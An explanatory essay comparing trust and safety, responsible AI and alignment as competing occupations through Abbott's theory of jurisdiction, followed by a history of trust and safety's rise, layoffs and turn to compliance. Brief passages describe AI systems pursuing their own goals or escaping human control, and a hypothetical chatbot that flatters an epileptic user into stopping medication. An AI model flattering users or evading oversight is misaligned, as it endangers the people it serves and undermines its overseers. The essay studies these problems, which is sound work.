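# Who handles AI harms: trust and safety, responsible AI and alignment as competing occupations

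## Jurisdiction, and the three occupations that claim AI harms

Trust and safety, responsible AI and alignment are three occupations whose members try to prevent harm from artificial intelligence, mostly as employees of technology companies. Trust and safety staff write and enforce rules against abuse of online services. Responsible AI staff review AI products for unfairness, lack of transparency and other effects on people. Alignment researchers try to make AI systems pursue the goals and follow the rules that their developers intend. The groups use different vocabularies but increasingly deal with the same products, such as a chatbot that can help a scammer and also flatter another user into a bad decision.

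Sociologists of the professions use the word *jurisdiction* for an occupation's accepted claim to define a kind of problem and to treat it. Jurisdiction over AI harms matters if it changes what gets done. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) argue that the tension between AI ethics and AI safety increasingly shapes which risks governments and firms prioritise and which they sideline. AI ethics, the research field from which corporate responsible AI grew, studies harms such as discrimination and loss of privacy. AI safety, the wider research field around alignment, centres on misuse, loss of control and catastrophe. Their argument implies that this tension ultimately affects staffing and budgets too, but it could be wrong, since other factors may determine budgets even when the fields disagree strongly.

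### Three kinds of working day

Trust and safety covers platform rules, content moderation, investigations and support for users, as described in *How Generative AI Empowers Attackers and Defenders* (Kelley, Rousso-Schindler and colleagues, 2026). The paper reports on six-hour workshops with 43 specialists in child safety, election integrity, hate and harassment, scams and violent extremism. Someone in the job might spend the morning deciding whether a threatening joke breaks the harassment policy and the afternoon tracing a ring of scam accounts. The volumes are large, with the American clearinghouse for child sexual abuse material receiving more than 20 million reports in 2024. Platforms find known images by comparing digital fingerprints of uploads with shared lists.

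The specialists at the workshops came from law, law enforcement, journalism, education, human rights, social science and machine learning. Some worked for civil society groups and universities, so the mix is only a rough indication of who does this work inside companies. Trust and safety generally deals with harm that someone does to another person, such as a scam or harassment, and responds by taking down the content, closing the account or reporting the case. The field has been moving toward building protections into products, but it still focuses mainly on attackers.

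Responsible AI staff usually start earlier, before anything has gone wrong. Guided by principles of fairness, accountability and transparency, they test whether a system performs worse for some groups of people, document models and datasets, and persuade product teams to make changes. In *Minimum Viable Ethics*, Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer (2024) interviewed 26 people in the United States with recent experience of this work, including software engineers, product and project managers, and researchers. The interviewees had little authority over the products they were trying to change. In this occupation, a system can be considered harmful without anyone being at fault. A screening tool that ranks qualified women lower than qualified men counts as harmful even if everyone who built it meant well and every user obeyed the rules. The remedy is better data, a different design or a review that the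 product must pass before release.

Alignment researchers work more like other machine-learning researchers. They train models, run experiments on them and write up the results. A standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's outputs and training pushes the model toward the kind they prefer. It works because judging an answer is often easier than producing one. But if a model knows more than its supervisor, judging its answers gets harder and the supervisor's approval means less, as *What Is AI Safety?* explains (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025). Researchers therefore look for methods of "scalable oversight". In one of these, debate, a second AI system attacks the first system's answer and a human judges which system won. To test such methods, researchers choose a subject in which the model is more capable than the supervisor but less capable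 than an expert, who then checks how well the supervisor did.

Alignment researchers trace harm to a gap between what developers wanted and what training rewarded. The worst case is a system more capable than people that pursues its own goals. The remedy is to change the training, the oversight or the model's internal workings. The literature gives only indirect evidence of where these researchers come from. *Building and Governing AI Systems* (2026) describes AI safety research as circulating largely in preprints from industry laboratories. The work that Harding and Kirk-Giannini survey comes from computer scientists at companies and universities, philosophers, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that was influential early in the field.

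The three occupations overlap more than these descriptions suggest. Content filters, for example, are software that screens what goes into a model and what comes out. Trust and safety teams rely on such classifiers to catch hate speech. Kelley and colleagues assign the work of making those classifiers fair and robust to responsible AI, while Harding and Kirk-Giannini count filters on a language model's inputs and outputs as AI safety research. All three occupations therefore have a reasonable claim to the same tool. Kelley and colleagues also make responsible AI responsible for stopping models from flattering users or misinterpreting goals, which is very close to what alignment researchers study, and they observe that many trust and safety roles resemble responsible AI jobs. Four of the five authors work at Google, and their broad definition is arguably itself an attempt to claim more work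 for responsible AI.

The labels are not clear-cut either. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) uses "Responsible AI" for the ethics and safety camps together. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh find that researchers in both fields worry about transparency, reproducibility and weak governance. A network analysis of over 6,000 papers in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) found that the two literatures are nonetheless largely separate.

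### Abbott's theory of professions

The main theory of how occupations fight over work comes from the sociologist Andrew Abbott's *The System of Professions* (1988). Abbott thought the main thing was the work itself and who controlled it, and that this was missing from most earlier scholarship, which took one profession at a time and asked how it acquired its schools, associations and licences. Abbott's earlier article on lawyers, *Jurisdictional Conflicts* (1986), gives the shortest version of the argument, which is that professions compete for work, so competition between them is the determining fact in their history.

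On this account, professional work has three parts. Diagnosis sorts a situation into a category that the profession recognises. Treatment is the action it takes. Inference is the reasoning that connects the two when the connection is not obvious, as when a doctor must choose between two drugs for a patient with several illnesses. An occupation's hold on a problem is secure when people accept its diagnosis, inference and treatment, and weakens when the inference becomes routine. Library cataloguing, one of Abbott's examples, was a specialist skill that passed to clerical staff after librarians codified it. Trust and safety risks a similar loss when moderation is done by checklist.

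Abstract knowledge lets a profession take over new problems. Medicine has general ideas about disease, so it can decide that alcoholism, hyperactivity in children or obesity is a medical matter, whereas a plumber's skill applies only to pipes. Abbott, quoted in Little (2008), *The professions as an object of study*, writes that "only a knowledge system governed by abstractions can redefine its problems and tasks". Licences and ethics codes do not give a profession this ability, because beauticians can have licences and estate agents can have ethics codes. If Abbott is right, alignment should be well placed to expand, because its diagnosis that "the training rewarded the wrong thing" fits flattery, bad medical advice and an attempt to escape human control. Responsible AI's concept of fairness also applies to many kinds of problem. A trust and safety judgement such as "this post breaks rule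 14" is too specific to extend in this way, although the field has more general knowledge about how abusers adapt.

Occupations press their claims in the workplace, in public opinion and in the law, and they can win in one and lose in another. For example, newspapers may treat alignment researchers as the authorities on dangerous AI while a company leaves a launch decision to its lawyers.

Abbott calls an arrangement that ends a dispute, or at least pauses it, a settlement. *Future of professional work* (Sako, Qian and Attolini, 2022) lists six kinds. The right-hand column below is hypothetical and shows what each kind could look like at an AI company.

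| Settlement | In older professions | What it could look like for AI harms |
|---|---|---|
| Full jurisdiction | Lawyers take on new digital tasks themselves | Alignment researchers alone decide whether a model is fit for release |
| Subordination | Paralegals work under lawyers | Moderators apply rules that a responsible AI team writes |
| Intellectual control | One profession controls the knowledge while others practise | Alignment researchers define a harmful output and product engineers build the filters |
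| Division of labour | Accountants and lawyers share tax work | Trust and safety handles malicious users, alignment handles misbehaving models |
| Advisory role | Clergy advise in areas that medicine and psychiatry control | Responsible AI staff comment on a launch that they cannot stop |
| Division by client | Physicians treated the upper class, surgeons the middle class, apothecaries the lower | One team covers consumer products, another covers business customers |

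One occupation's gain in jurisdiction is usually another's loss, because jurisdiction is a claim to be the one people turn to for a task, and two occupations cannot both be that. Psychotherapists took personal troubles from the clergy, who did not get them back. *Muscling in and Making Space*, a study of surgical care for older people, quotes Abbott's image of "carnivorous competitors that grow in strength as they engulf jurisdictions". But new technology sometimes creates work that nobody held before, as computers did, and then a group can grow without taking anything from a neighbour. A good deal of AI work began like that, but occupations have to compete for it once there is a fixed number of posts to fill.

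Some quantitative evidence supports the idea that jurisdiction affects who gets new tasks. Sako and colleagues studied online job adverts from 2014 to 2020 to see who was expected to have digital skills in and around legal work. They predicted that lawyers with tight control over their field would keep digital tasks for themselves or hand them to paralegals, while lawyers with looser control would share them with outsiders such as data scientists. They found support for this when they compared the United States with Britain, traditional British law firms with newer kinds of legal business, and the legal sector with other sectors. However, law is one of the best-defended professions, so applying the result to AI companies requires caution.

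### One bad answer, three diagnoses

Suppose a user with epilepsy tells a chatbot they have gone a year without a seizure and asks whether they can stop taking their tablets. The chatbot congratulates them and says yes. This advice is dangerous because stopping suddenly can bring the seizures back.

A trust and safety analyst sees a policy violation. The service has a rule against telling people to abandon prescribed treatment, and the filter missed this case because the conversation was friendly and contained no alarming words. If the service has no such rule, the analyst sees a gap in the policy instead. The analyst's inference is about how many conversations look like this one and how badly they could end. The treatment is a tighter rule, a better filter, a standard reply that sends such questions to a doctor, and a search of the logs for other people who got the same answer. This might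 take days. The case doesn't quite fit the frame, since there is no attacker to ban and the harmful answer came from the company's own product.

A responsible AI reviewer asks what happened before launch. The impact assessment, which sets out whom a product may affect and how, described the chatbot as a source of general information. Nobody considered people with chronic illnesses or tested the chatbot for them. The reviewer infers from this user's case who else the assessment left out, such as people who cannot easily see a doctor and will rely on the chatbot more. The reviewer would redo the assessment, bring in clinicians and patients, add test cases, and perhaps hold back the next version until it passes them.

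An alignment researcher would attribute the answer to a flaw in the model's training. On this view, the people who rated the model's outputs liked agreeable replies, so training rewarded agreement when the developers wanted good advice. The researcher can check this explanation by testing whether the model also praises terrible business plans and approves broken code. The fix is to change what training rewards and then test for flattery in general. This is slow, but if the explanation is right, it corrects thousands of cases that no rule-writer would have thought of. If the explanation is wrong, users with epilepsy keep getting bad advice in the meantime.

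All of these diagnoses can be true at once, and a rich company could pay for every treatment. The occupations compete over the narrower questions of who takes charge of the incident, whose test the next model has to pass, and who gets the new posts in next year's budget. The diagnosis affects that budget, because a manager who reads "policy violation" will hire different people from one who reads "faulty training objective".

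### Boundary work, closure and the argument over "AI safety"

Abbott's theory covers the contest for tasks, and Gieryn's idea of boundary-work covers the arguments that go with it. In *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science*, Gieryn (1983) found that scientists rely largely on contrasts with rivals to persuade the public that they deserve authority and money. The Victorian physicist John Tyndall stressed that science rests on useful fact when the rival was religion, and stressed pure theory when the rivals were engineers and mechanics. Anatomists in Edinburgh defined science to exclude phrenology, the study of character from the shape of the skull.

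Gieryn names three occasions on which people draw such lines: when they want to expand into a domain that others claim, when they want to monopolise a field by branding others inside it as amateurs or frauds, and when they want to protect their autonomy by placing the blame for bad consequences outside their field. A 1982 panel of the US National Academy of Sciences did the last of these when it argued that Soviet gains from American technology owed very little to university research. Gieryn does not accuse anyone of bad faith, since science really is both practical and theoretical, and interests affect which of the true descriptions people choose. People who argue about the boundaries of AI safety deserve the same charity.

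That argument is the best example of boundary work in this area, and Harding and Kirk-Giannini describe it well by distinguishing three conceptions of the field. On the Safety Conception, AI safety is research that aims to prevent or reduce any harm from AI systems, so it includes much of the work on bias as well as work on human extinction. On the Catastrophic Conception, the field is exclusively or primarily about disasters from future systems. On the Engineering Conception, work counts as AI safety if it applies the techniques of safety engineering to AI, such as identifying hazards and estimating their likelihood.

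Harding and Kirk-Giannini show that many researchers and organisations work with the Catastrophic Conception even where their official definitions are broader. They cite the Wikipedia article on AI safety, which starts with accidents and misuse in general, then adds that the field is particularly concerned with existential risks. They object that this conception marginalises bias, privacy, misinformation and economic harm. The Engineering Conception would instead exclude philosophical work on alignment and proposals for licensing large models, which plainly aim to reduce harm.

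Harding and Kirk-Giannini recommend the Safety Conception, and they want researchers on social harms to have a voice when politicians discuss AI safety. This is a sensible plan for reducing harm, but it is less neutral about jurisdiction than it looks. They accept that questions about power, legitimacy and justice for people whom AI has already harmed mostly fall outside harm reduction, and many AI ethics scholars care most about those questions. Such a scholar could fairly reply that the broad definition covers only part of AI ethics, and puts that part under another field's name.

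*AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) points out that the *International AI Safety Report* counts malicious use as a safety matter. People who work in trust and safety or computer security deal with fraud and abuse every day, so a wide definition of AI safety overlaps with their work.

Boundary work becomes much more powerful when a group can turn it into *closure*, which means restricting who may do the work, usually through credentials, licences or membership. Faulconbridge, Sarwar and Spring, in *How professionals adapt to artificial intelligence*, give the example of pharmacists, who may dispense drugs, and pharmacy assistants, who may only manage the supply under a pharmacist's direction. The state generally backs such a rule, but no comparable rule prevents a company from asking a marketing manager to approve a chatbot.

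### Where the theory fits badly

An AI company can dissolve its responsible AI team and give the team's reviews to product managers, and the occupation has no legal means of objecting. In medicine, a doctor dismissed by a hospital is still a doctor, and the hospital cannot assign prescribing to its accountants. Mittelstadt (2019) pointed out in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* that AI development is not a unified profession and lacks the sanctions that can end a doctor's career.

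The lawyers and accountants whom sociologists often study are in an even stronger position. The firms in Faulconbridge and colleagues' research are partnerships, which give their professionals a great deal of autonomy. Nobody in trust and safety has that kind of protection from head office. The literature partly accounts for this difference. Besides competitive boundary work, Faulconbridge and colleagues describe a "configurational" kind, in which people outside a boundary rearrange it for others, as hospital managers have done with doctors and nurses. This may well be the main kind in AI companies, where the three occupations make their claims to executives, who decide between them.

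Abbott never made licences the mark of a profession, so the missing licence is only a limited problem for his theory. But without one, any occupation that wins jurisdiction could easily lose it. People also move easily between the groups because the job descriptions are similar. *Building and Governing AI Systems* notes that the names have come in waves, from algorithmic fairness to responsible AI to AI safety, and takes this as a sign that the communities have not yet consolidated as disciplines. If the same person runs the same tests under a new title, it is hard to say that one occupation has beaten another. Sako and colleagues suggest treating settlements that involve an emerging profession as temporary stages, which seems right here.

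Abbott's theory is also poor at forecasting. A 2019 review of his book from the library and information field, also titled *The system of professions*, concludes that the theory can indicate where contests will break out but not who will win them, because it has too many variables and no way to weigh them.

### Three explanations for who gets the work

Competition between occupations is only one possible reason why one kind of AI risk gains staff while another loses them. A risk that was minor may have become serious, or the employer may be cutting costs and meeting legal duties, with little interest in which occupation does what. *Measuring the Machine* accepts that financial interests and competitive drives contribute to the split between ethics and safety researchers, but calls it simplistic to treat them as the full explanation.

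Competition would be a convincing explanation for a shift in spending if the shift came soon after one group persuaded executives or the public to describe a problem in its terms, and incidents and laws had not changed. Stronger evidence would come from two companies with similar products and the same legal duties, where different occupations are in charge and spending differs accordingly. A total budget that stays flat while one team grows and a neighbouring team shrinks also suggests competition.

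If companies are responding to real changes in risk, their spending should follow incidents and the measured abilities of models, even when their internal politics are very different. The strongest evidence would be groups acting against their own interest. For example, if an alignment team gave up positions because the danger had turned out to be ordinary fraud, it would be hard to explain that as an attempt to gain staff and influence.

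Costs and legal duties produce a different pattern. Companies cut all three groups at the same time as they lay off staff elsewhere. They keep work that a statute, regulator or lawsuit requires, whatever its title or department, and drop voluntary work even when the people doing it are famous. These changes coincide with earnings reports and compliance deadlines.

The explanations overlap. Law is one of Abbott's arenas, so a legal duty may exist because an occupation campaigned for it. There is also no neutral measure of which risks are serious, since much of the evidence comes from the occupations themselves. Trust and safety counts reports of abuse, responsible AI measures disparities between groups, and alignment tests what models can do and are inclined to do. Each method is best at finding the harms that the occupation using it handles. The order of events therefore matters, especially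 who was saying what before the budget changed. A team may also close and the titles change while roughly the same people keep running the same checks with the same money.

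## Trust and safety: from content moderation to a profession to legal compliance

The technology industry has used the phrase "trust and safety" since at least 1999, and eBay was an early adopter, according to Blackwell (2025) in *Content Moderation Futures*. An auction site had reason to want such a team because buyers had to trust strangers to send the goods, and somebody had to stop people selling illegal ones. Most website owners of the period deleted bad comments and blocked spammers as they saw fit, and almost no technology company had a dedicated team before the early 2000s, according to *The Evolution of Trust & Safety*, a history from the Trust & Safety Professional Association (TSPA).

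Law shaped the work from the beginning. In the United States, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act (1996) protected websites from liability for most of what their users posted and left them free to moderate it. For copyright, the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (1998) instead required a formal procedure for handling complaints. In Europe, the E-Commerce Directive (2000) protected hosts only if they quickly removed illegal content once they knew about it. Companies set up many trust and safety teams partly to comply with these rules, which TSPA gives as a reason some teams remain close to the legal department. Critics who describe compliance as a recent change in the field are therefore only partly right.

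Within those rules, individual employees had a lot of discretion. Daphne Keller (2024), in *The Rise of the Compliant Speech Platform*, recalls that as a Google lawyer in 2004 she dealt with a fraternity upset that its secret handshake had become public and, a day later, with a politician in Turkey who wanted the company to hide unfavourable news coverage. Google declined, and the politician dropped the request. In early 2009 Twitter had one employee working on spam and abuse, Del Harvey, who then hired a second. The law professor Danielle Citron told Jackson (2025), in *Considering Trust and Safety's Past, Present, and Future*, that Harvey wanted help explaining to the people in charge what online stalking looked like and how much harm it did. In Abbott's terms, Harvey had a diagnosis but still had to persuade the people who controlled the budget to accept it.

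Citron dates the big increase in funding and published rules to around 2014, when harassers targeted women in the games industry, thieves published celebrities' private photographs, and advertisers objected to their brands appearing next to rape threats. Citron thinks the advertisers mattered most. Jeff Allen, a former Facebook data scientist, told Jackson that a few employees would usually warn about a problem for a year without anyone listening, until a scandal gave them their chance. After the 2016 election, Facebook found that a Russian propaganda operation had used its Pages product to reach more than 100 million Americans, and it told every product team to set up an "integrity" group. Companies provided money in response to incidents like these, and people who had already named the problem were well placed to spend it.

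*The Evolution of Trust and Safety* (Citron and Waldman, 2026) reports that by the mid-2010s the largest social media companies had hundreds of trust and safety employees and thousands of contractors. The field then quickly gained professional institutions, including a professional association in 2020, the *Journal of Online Trust and Safety* in 2021, and the association's conference, TrustCon, in 2022. Stanford also hosted a research conference in 2022. According to *Introduction to Trust and Safety*, a draft textbook by Alex Stamos and Shelby Grossman, Stanford instructors also started a teaching consortium, and dozens of other universities now offer courses similar to Stanford's.

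The association had little control over the workforce, though. Blackwell cites the association's estimate that more than 100,000 people work in trust and safety worldwide, while Citron and Waldman put its membership at over 2,000, or roughly one worker in fifty. Companies can also hire people who aren't members.

### What trust and safety workers claim to know

Trust and safety work involves much more than deleting posts. In *Trust and Safety Work* (2024), which TSPA summarises, the researcher Toby Shulruff analysed 112 job postings and interviewed six professionals. Shulruff calls the work "a type of internal governance" and divides it into six functions: responding to incidents, writing policies, looking for unreported risks, building internal tools, advising product teams, and working with colleagues and outside partners. The sample leaves out most of the lowest-level workers. Shulruff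 acknowledges in *Trust & Safety*, a later account of the project, that the postings did not cover the outsourced moderators who review upsetting material for low wages.

The omission matters because outsourced moderation is the part of the job that companies have codified most. A contract moderator reviews hundreds of items a day and decides each in seconds, according to Blackwell, so a rule about artistic nudity has to be simple enough for tens of thousands of moderators, or a machine, to apply in roughly the same way. As with library cataloguing, codified work was easy to hand over. Platforms first sent it to cheaper workers and then automated much of it.

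Some trust and safety expertise is hard to write down. Shulruff and Menking (2026), in *I Tend to Run to Problems That People Run Away From*, analysed interviews with 47 current and former professionals, most of whom had been managers or directors. They conclude that the expertise is based on "affective-relational" skills, such as seeing several sides of a dispute, noticing one's own bias and translating between departments. An investigator has to listen to someone reporting abuse with enough sympathy to get the facts and enough doubt to check them. Both help the investigator decide whether the report describes a real threat, so emotion is part of the reasoning and not only a strain that comes with the job.

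That kind of expertise is probably harder to defend as abstract knowledge, though psychotherapy shows that emotion is not the reason. Shulruff and Menking take their framework from research on psychotherapists, and Abbott uses psychotherapy as a case of an occupation that successfully took work from another. Psychotherapists also depend on listening, but they have theories about why it helps and schools that teach them. Trust and safety requires no particular education, training or licence, and Shulruff and Menking concede that it arguably does not yet qualify as a profession. One of their interviewees attributed the work to an "intrinsic nature" as a protector, going back to defending friends in the schoolyard. This is a bad basis for jurisdiction, because an executive can reply that many people in other departments are kind too.

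One professional interviewed argued that teams will inevitably make many errors and should therefore choose the action whose errors they will least regret, for example by preventing physical harm to one person even if this inconveniences another. This rule would apply to chatbots as easily as to social networks. The journal's founders defined the subject as the study of how people abuse the internet to cause harm, "often using products the way they are designed to work". If companies accepted this definition, trust and safety teams would have grounds for a say in product design, since a product could be dangerous without any bug. But Shulruff and Menking's interviewees complained that colleagues saw them as blocking new products.

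Some of the occupation's other methods come from elsewhere. Lawfare describes how Twitter's staff worked by precedent, checking that each new decision was consistent with earlier ones. This is a sensible way to be fair, but lawyers were using it long before trust and safety teams did.

Academic research has not filled the gap either. In *Bridging Theory & Practice*, Knittel and Menking reviewed 75 academic works on harassment and cyberbullying and found none that analysed posts that platforms had removed or altered. Researchers were mostly studying what moderators had left up, so someone trained on this research would learn little about the content moderators act on. The review covered only two disciplines and two keywords, and other areas may do better.

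People also disagree about what the job is for. Shulruff and Menking found that the most common motive was protecting users. They also report that Denyer Willis, in a 2023 study with 64 interviews, concluded that trust and safety staff mainly protect their companies. Both findings could be right, since people may join to protect users and be paid to protect the firm. But Shulruff and Menking rely on professionals' accounts of their own motives, and a nonprofit in the field ran their study, so it is partly an argument on the occupation's behalf. Executives who share Denyer Willis's view can reasonably ask why lawyers should not do the job instead.

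### The retreat, from 2021 to 2025

Facebook began to pull back from integrity work in early 2021, more than a year before the industry's mass layoffs, so general cost-cutting does not explain the change well. It reorganised its civic integrity team, and by Allen's estimate about half the people on it learned that there were no more integrity posts for them. Former employees founded the Integrity Institute that year to make publicly the arguments they had been losing inside the company.

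Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022 and immediately cut its workforce in half. According to Blackwell, the cuts took nearly a third of the trust and safety team. Musk also reinstated more than 6,000 banned accounts, and the average share of hate speech on the platform quadrupled within weeks. The company also eliminated its security, public policy and human rights teams, the American broadcaster KTVZ reported. In January 2023 it laid off at least a dozen more people in Dublin and Singapore, including the head of site integrity for Asia-Pacific, according to Wagner (2023).

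If Twitter lost half its staff and trust and safety lost nearly a third, the first round of cuts affected trust and safety less than the rest of the company. The reinstated accounts are better evidence that the occupation lost control. Trust and safety staff had decided each ban under written rules, and a new owner reversed thousands of those decisions.

Other companies followed with layoffs, and people disagree about how hard these hit trust and safety. The Shorenstein Center's *Information quality may decrease as companies cut back on trust and safety* says that Meta's 21,000 job cuts had an "outsized effect" on the work, and one of Shulruff and Menking's interviewees said that layoffs affected every department but usually "gutted" trust and safety. Allen told Jackson that the cuts looked fairly even across each company, except for user research and partnership teams at Meta. The disagreement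 can't be settled without a count of jobs by department.

Allen's exception is informative, though, because user researchers ran the surveys and focus groups about bad experiences on the platform. They did the part of Shulruff's list that involves finding harms before anyone reports them, and a company can cut this work without any visible failure the next day. Mark Zuckerberg also talked in 2023 about which occupations Meta wanted, as well as about money. He said the company had hired many leading experts outside engineering and would return to "a more optimal ratio", KTVZ reported.

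In January 2025, shortly before Donald Trump's second inauguration, Meta ended third-party fact-checking in the United States in favour of notes written by users, greatly reduced automated detection and demotion of posts, and added new exceptions to its hate speech policy. It also announced that it would move trust and safety teams from California to Texas. The Oversight Board, the outside body that hears appeals against Meta's decisions, stayed in place, as IHRB's *Unpacking the human rights consequences of social media moderation backsliding* notes. A month later, TikTok began laying off trust and safety staff in Asia, Europe, the Middle East and Africa, although its chief executive had pledged under oath to spend more than $2 billion on the work, according to Ascott (2025), in *TikTok Slashes Trust And Safety Team*.

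For *The end of trust and safety?*, Moran and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 professionals about the layoffs of 2022 and 2023 and their aftermath. The interviewees worked in gaming, online marketplaces and AI as well as social media content policy. Moran and colleagues write that layoffs, political backlash and changing executive priorities may threaten the field's existence. One interviewee suspected that companies were testing "how little moderation they can do". Others still argued that the work enables profit, because a brand like Coca-Cola will not advertise beside a white supremacist post.

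The business case for moderation has weakened in recent years. Twitter, now X, lost revenue as users and advertisers left, but by mid-2025 some advertisers seemed to be coming back. *A Realist Perspective on Trust & Safety* (Jackson, 2025) points out that Meta's share price reached a record after it loosened its hate speech rules. An executive could therefore cut moderation without being punished by the market, which is what mattered for the people whose jobs depended on the business case. Moderation may still be worth something to a business, since share prices respond to many things and investors were excited about AI at the time.

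### The censorship charge

The public argument against moderation had started years earlier. Conservative politicians in the United States accused platforms of suppressing their views and pursued the accusation through lawsuits, hearings and proposed laws. Citron and Penney (2024), in *Empowering Speech by Moderating It*, describe a congressional hearing at which a member shouted "How dare you" at Yoel Roth, Twitter's former head of trust and safety, over a supposed secret restriction on the member's posts. There was no evidence for the restriction, and former Twitter executives denied it. Citron and Penney object to the attack's underlying assumption that moderation can only reduce free expression. Threats and stalking also silence people, so removing such abuse can let more people speak.

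The charge was effective because it redefined the work. Trust and safety staff thought they were dealing with abuse, but their opponents told the public that they were dealing with opinions. Platforms do make contestable decisions about lawful speech, and someone can object to private companies making them without believing in a conspiracy. But the campaign went well beyond that objection. People spread lies and published private details about Roth, who then had to leave home, according to the technology blog Techdirt.

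Politics had also strengthened the occupation. In 2020, when Facebook employees wanted action against one of President Trump's posts, Zuckerberg told him in a phone call, "I have a staff problem." Employees who can easily find other jobs have some influence over a chief executive, even without a licence or a union. Jackson contrasts that episode with the following years, when many of those staff lost their jobs and the market for technology workers weakened.

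By the summer of 2025, trust and safety staff had mostly stopped speaking publicly. In Platformer's *Is anyone left to defend trust and safety?* (2025), the journalist Casey Newton complained that no leader in the field had resigned in public over the year's reversals. People at TrustCon told Newton that they feared for their safety and their jobs. The association's director, Charlotte Willner, said that "nobody is supposed to see you" in the field. Techdirt replied that Newton was asking for martyrs, and that people who assess risk for a living had seen what happened to Roth and reasonably decided to stay quiet. Techdirt seems right about the individuals, but their silence still hurt the occupation, which cannot easily win a public argument when its members are afraid to take part.

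### Is the field ending or changing?

Citron and Waldman argue that trust and safety is turning into compliance rather than disappearing, so that people who used to push for safer products now fill in paperwork. They say the layoffs get too much attention. Waldman told Jackson that the shift would have been a problem even if nobody had been fired.

The argument relies on the sociologist Lauren Edelman's idea of *legal endogeneity*, which means that the organisations a law regulates end up deciding much of what it means in practice. A statute might require a platform to reduce risks to children. In-house lawyers turn this into a memo, a product manager turns the memo into a list of tasks, and an engineer builds what the list describes. Each of them understands the job differently, so the requirement changes along the way even if everyone acts in good faith, and "make this safer for children"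 may become "add an age box and keep a record".

Waldman adds that a company can weaken a team by reorganising it, without cutting total spending. If the company splits the team's budget among four departments, the team has to ask four people for money instead of one. Companies can also let staff set up ambitious safety groups but give those groups no access to anyone with power. On this view, the important loss occurs when work that reached across the whole company, including product design, becomes a task inside one department.

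Jackson (2025), in *Is Trust & Safety Dead, or Just Evolving?*, finds two weaknesses in Citron and Waldman's argument. First, they turn to politics late, although public pressure and the threat of regulation had backed many of the field's achievements. Second, the harms people complained about in 2025, such as AI spam and sexual images made without consent, came from companies that seemed not to care rather than from too much compliance. In the later conversation, Jackson also asked why legal duties should be a ceiling on what companies do when they could be a floor. Waldman answered that compliance need not mean doing the minimum, and that companies do more when they have staff who want to and structures that let them. This is a fair answer, but it makes the outcome depend on who works there and how much power they have, so the layoffs matter here too.

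Staffing fits the account that trust and safety is turning into compliance better than the account that it is ending. If the field were simply ending, platforms would cut people who handle legal duties along with everyone else, rather than keep them while voluntary work shrinks. Trust and safety workers told Platformer that their own jobs were mostly unchanged, and that they were busy with age checks and systems to detect the grooming of children because new laws had forced companies to pay attention. No comparable law required fact-checking in the United States or user research at Meta, and "ending" is an accurate description for people who did that kind of work.

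The European Union passed its Digital Services Act in 2022, the same year that Musk bought Twitter. A company could therefore cut staff whose work the law did not require and hire others to meet its legal duties at about the same time, for separate reasons. This timing makes it difficult to tell whether one change caused the other.

### How the new laws create work

The Digital Services Act (DSA) regulates how platforms make decisions, and complying takes a great deal of labour. If YouTube removes a comment, it must tell the user why and file a report in an EU database with more than a dozen pieces of information about the decision. The reports have fixed categories. Keller found that a platform could choose "gender-based violence" as its reason but had no equivalent for violence based on sexual orientation. An employee can add an explanation, but picking a category is quicker, and Keller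 suspects that platforms may eventually write their own rules to match the list.

By October 2024 the database held over nine billion reports on decisions made since August 2023, or roughly 20 million a day. Software files these reports. People translate the platform's rules into the EU's categories, build the software, and check that the translation and the software are right. The duty applies to far more than the largest platforms, and Keller notes that even a platform with a hundred employees has to file reports.

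The largest platforms must also assess and reduce "systemic risks" to values such as civic discourse, human dignity and the rights of the child, and pay for a yearly audit by an outside firm such as Deloitte or Ernst & Young. These values can conflict. Keller's example is the famous photograph of a naked, burned girl fleeing a napalm attack in Vietnam, which is both an important historical document and a picture of a suffering child. One auditor told Keller that auditors would ask what process produced the platform's rule and what data justified it. They are not supposed to say whether the platform should allow the photograph. A trust and safety team therefore needs meeting minutes, measurements and a written rationale, whatever it decides.

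Britain's Online Safety Act (2023) creates similar work through somewhat different requirements. Services must assess the risk that users will encounter illegal content, keep a written record of the assessment and take proportionate measures against the risks. Services that children are likely to use have further duties to protect them. The communications regulator, Ofcom, can fine companies that don't comply. Much of the work is assessing the risks and showing that the measures match the assessment.

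A market has grown up around these duties. Protiviti (2026), a consultancy that sells help with them, tells technology companies that they now have to show "documented, functioning systems" for preventing illegal content, whereas before it was enough for such content to be absent. Protiviti has a commercial reason to exaggerate the change, but its description agrees with that of Keller, who has no such interest.

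### Keller's criticism and the case for legal duties

Keller worries mainly about speech. A bank that does more than the money-laundering rules require loses a little money, but a platform that does more than the law requires may delete posts that people had a right to publish. Regulators say that they govern systems and leave the content rules to companies, but a platform that must "mitigate" risks to a regulator's satisfaction will probably try to guess what the regulator dislikes. Keller cites the public letters in which the EU commissioner Thierry Breton demanded changes to moderation as a case where an official openly went beyond governing systems.

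The duties also take staff away from other tasks. A moderator at a smaller platform told Keller that the team now spent too much time on work "that is not keeping anybody safe". Another said that even modest experiments required so much internal process that little room was left for new ideas. Large companies can meet the duties more easily, since they have big teams and people in Brussels to negotiate the standards. Smaller ones may block European users or buy an off-the-shelf system, which would make platforms more alike.

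Measurement is also a problem. Regulators can count how quickly a platform resolves complaints, so professionals expect them to care about speed. A moderator under time pressure will prefer a violation that takes one click to record over one that takes five, even if the second is more serious. Trust and safety is especially vulnerable to this problem because, as Shulruff and Menking's interviews suggest, much of the skill lies in gathering context and listening to people who disagree, which response times don't capture well.

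Keller nevertheless accepts that much of the change is justified. Companies that control so much of public life should answer to someone, and outsiders cannot check decisions that leave no record. Without standard procedures, Keller writes, platforms can only "check their own homework". The old discretion looked good when a thoughtful lawyer at Google was using it, but less so to a user whose post disappeared without explanation. A new owner could also abolish the arrangement in a week.

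Jackson goes further and argues that state power may be the only force, short of a mass consumer movement, that can change how the largest companies behave. Jackson cites Brazil, where the Supreme Court threatened to ban X outright and platforms complied with its orders, but admits that a government willing to censor can use the same methods. Techdirt considers the conclusion odd, because people at TrustCon kept saying that regulation was making their jobs harder. Keller's essay came up so often at TrustCon that Techdirt calls it the conference's unofficial article.

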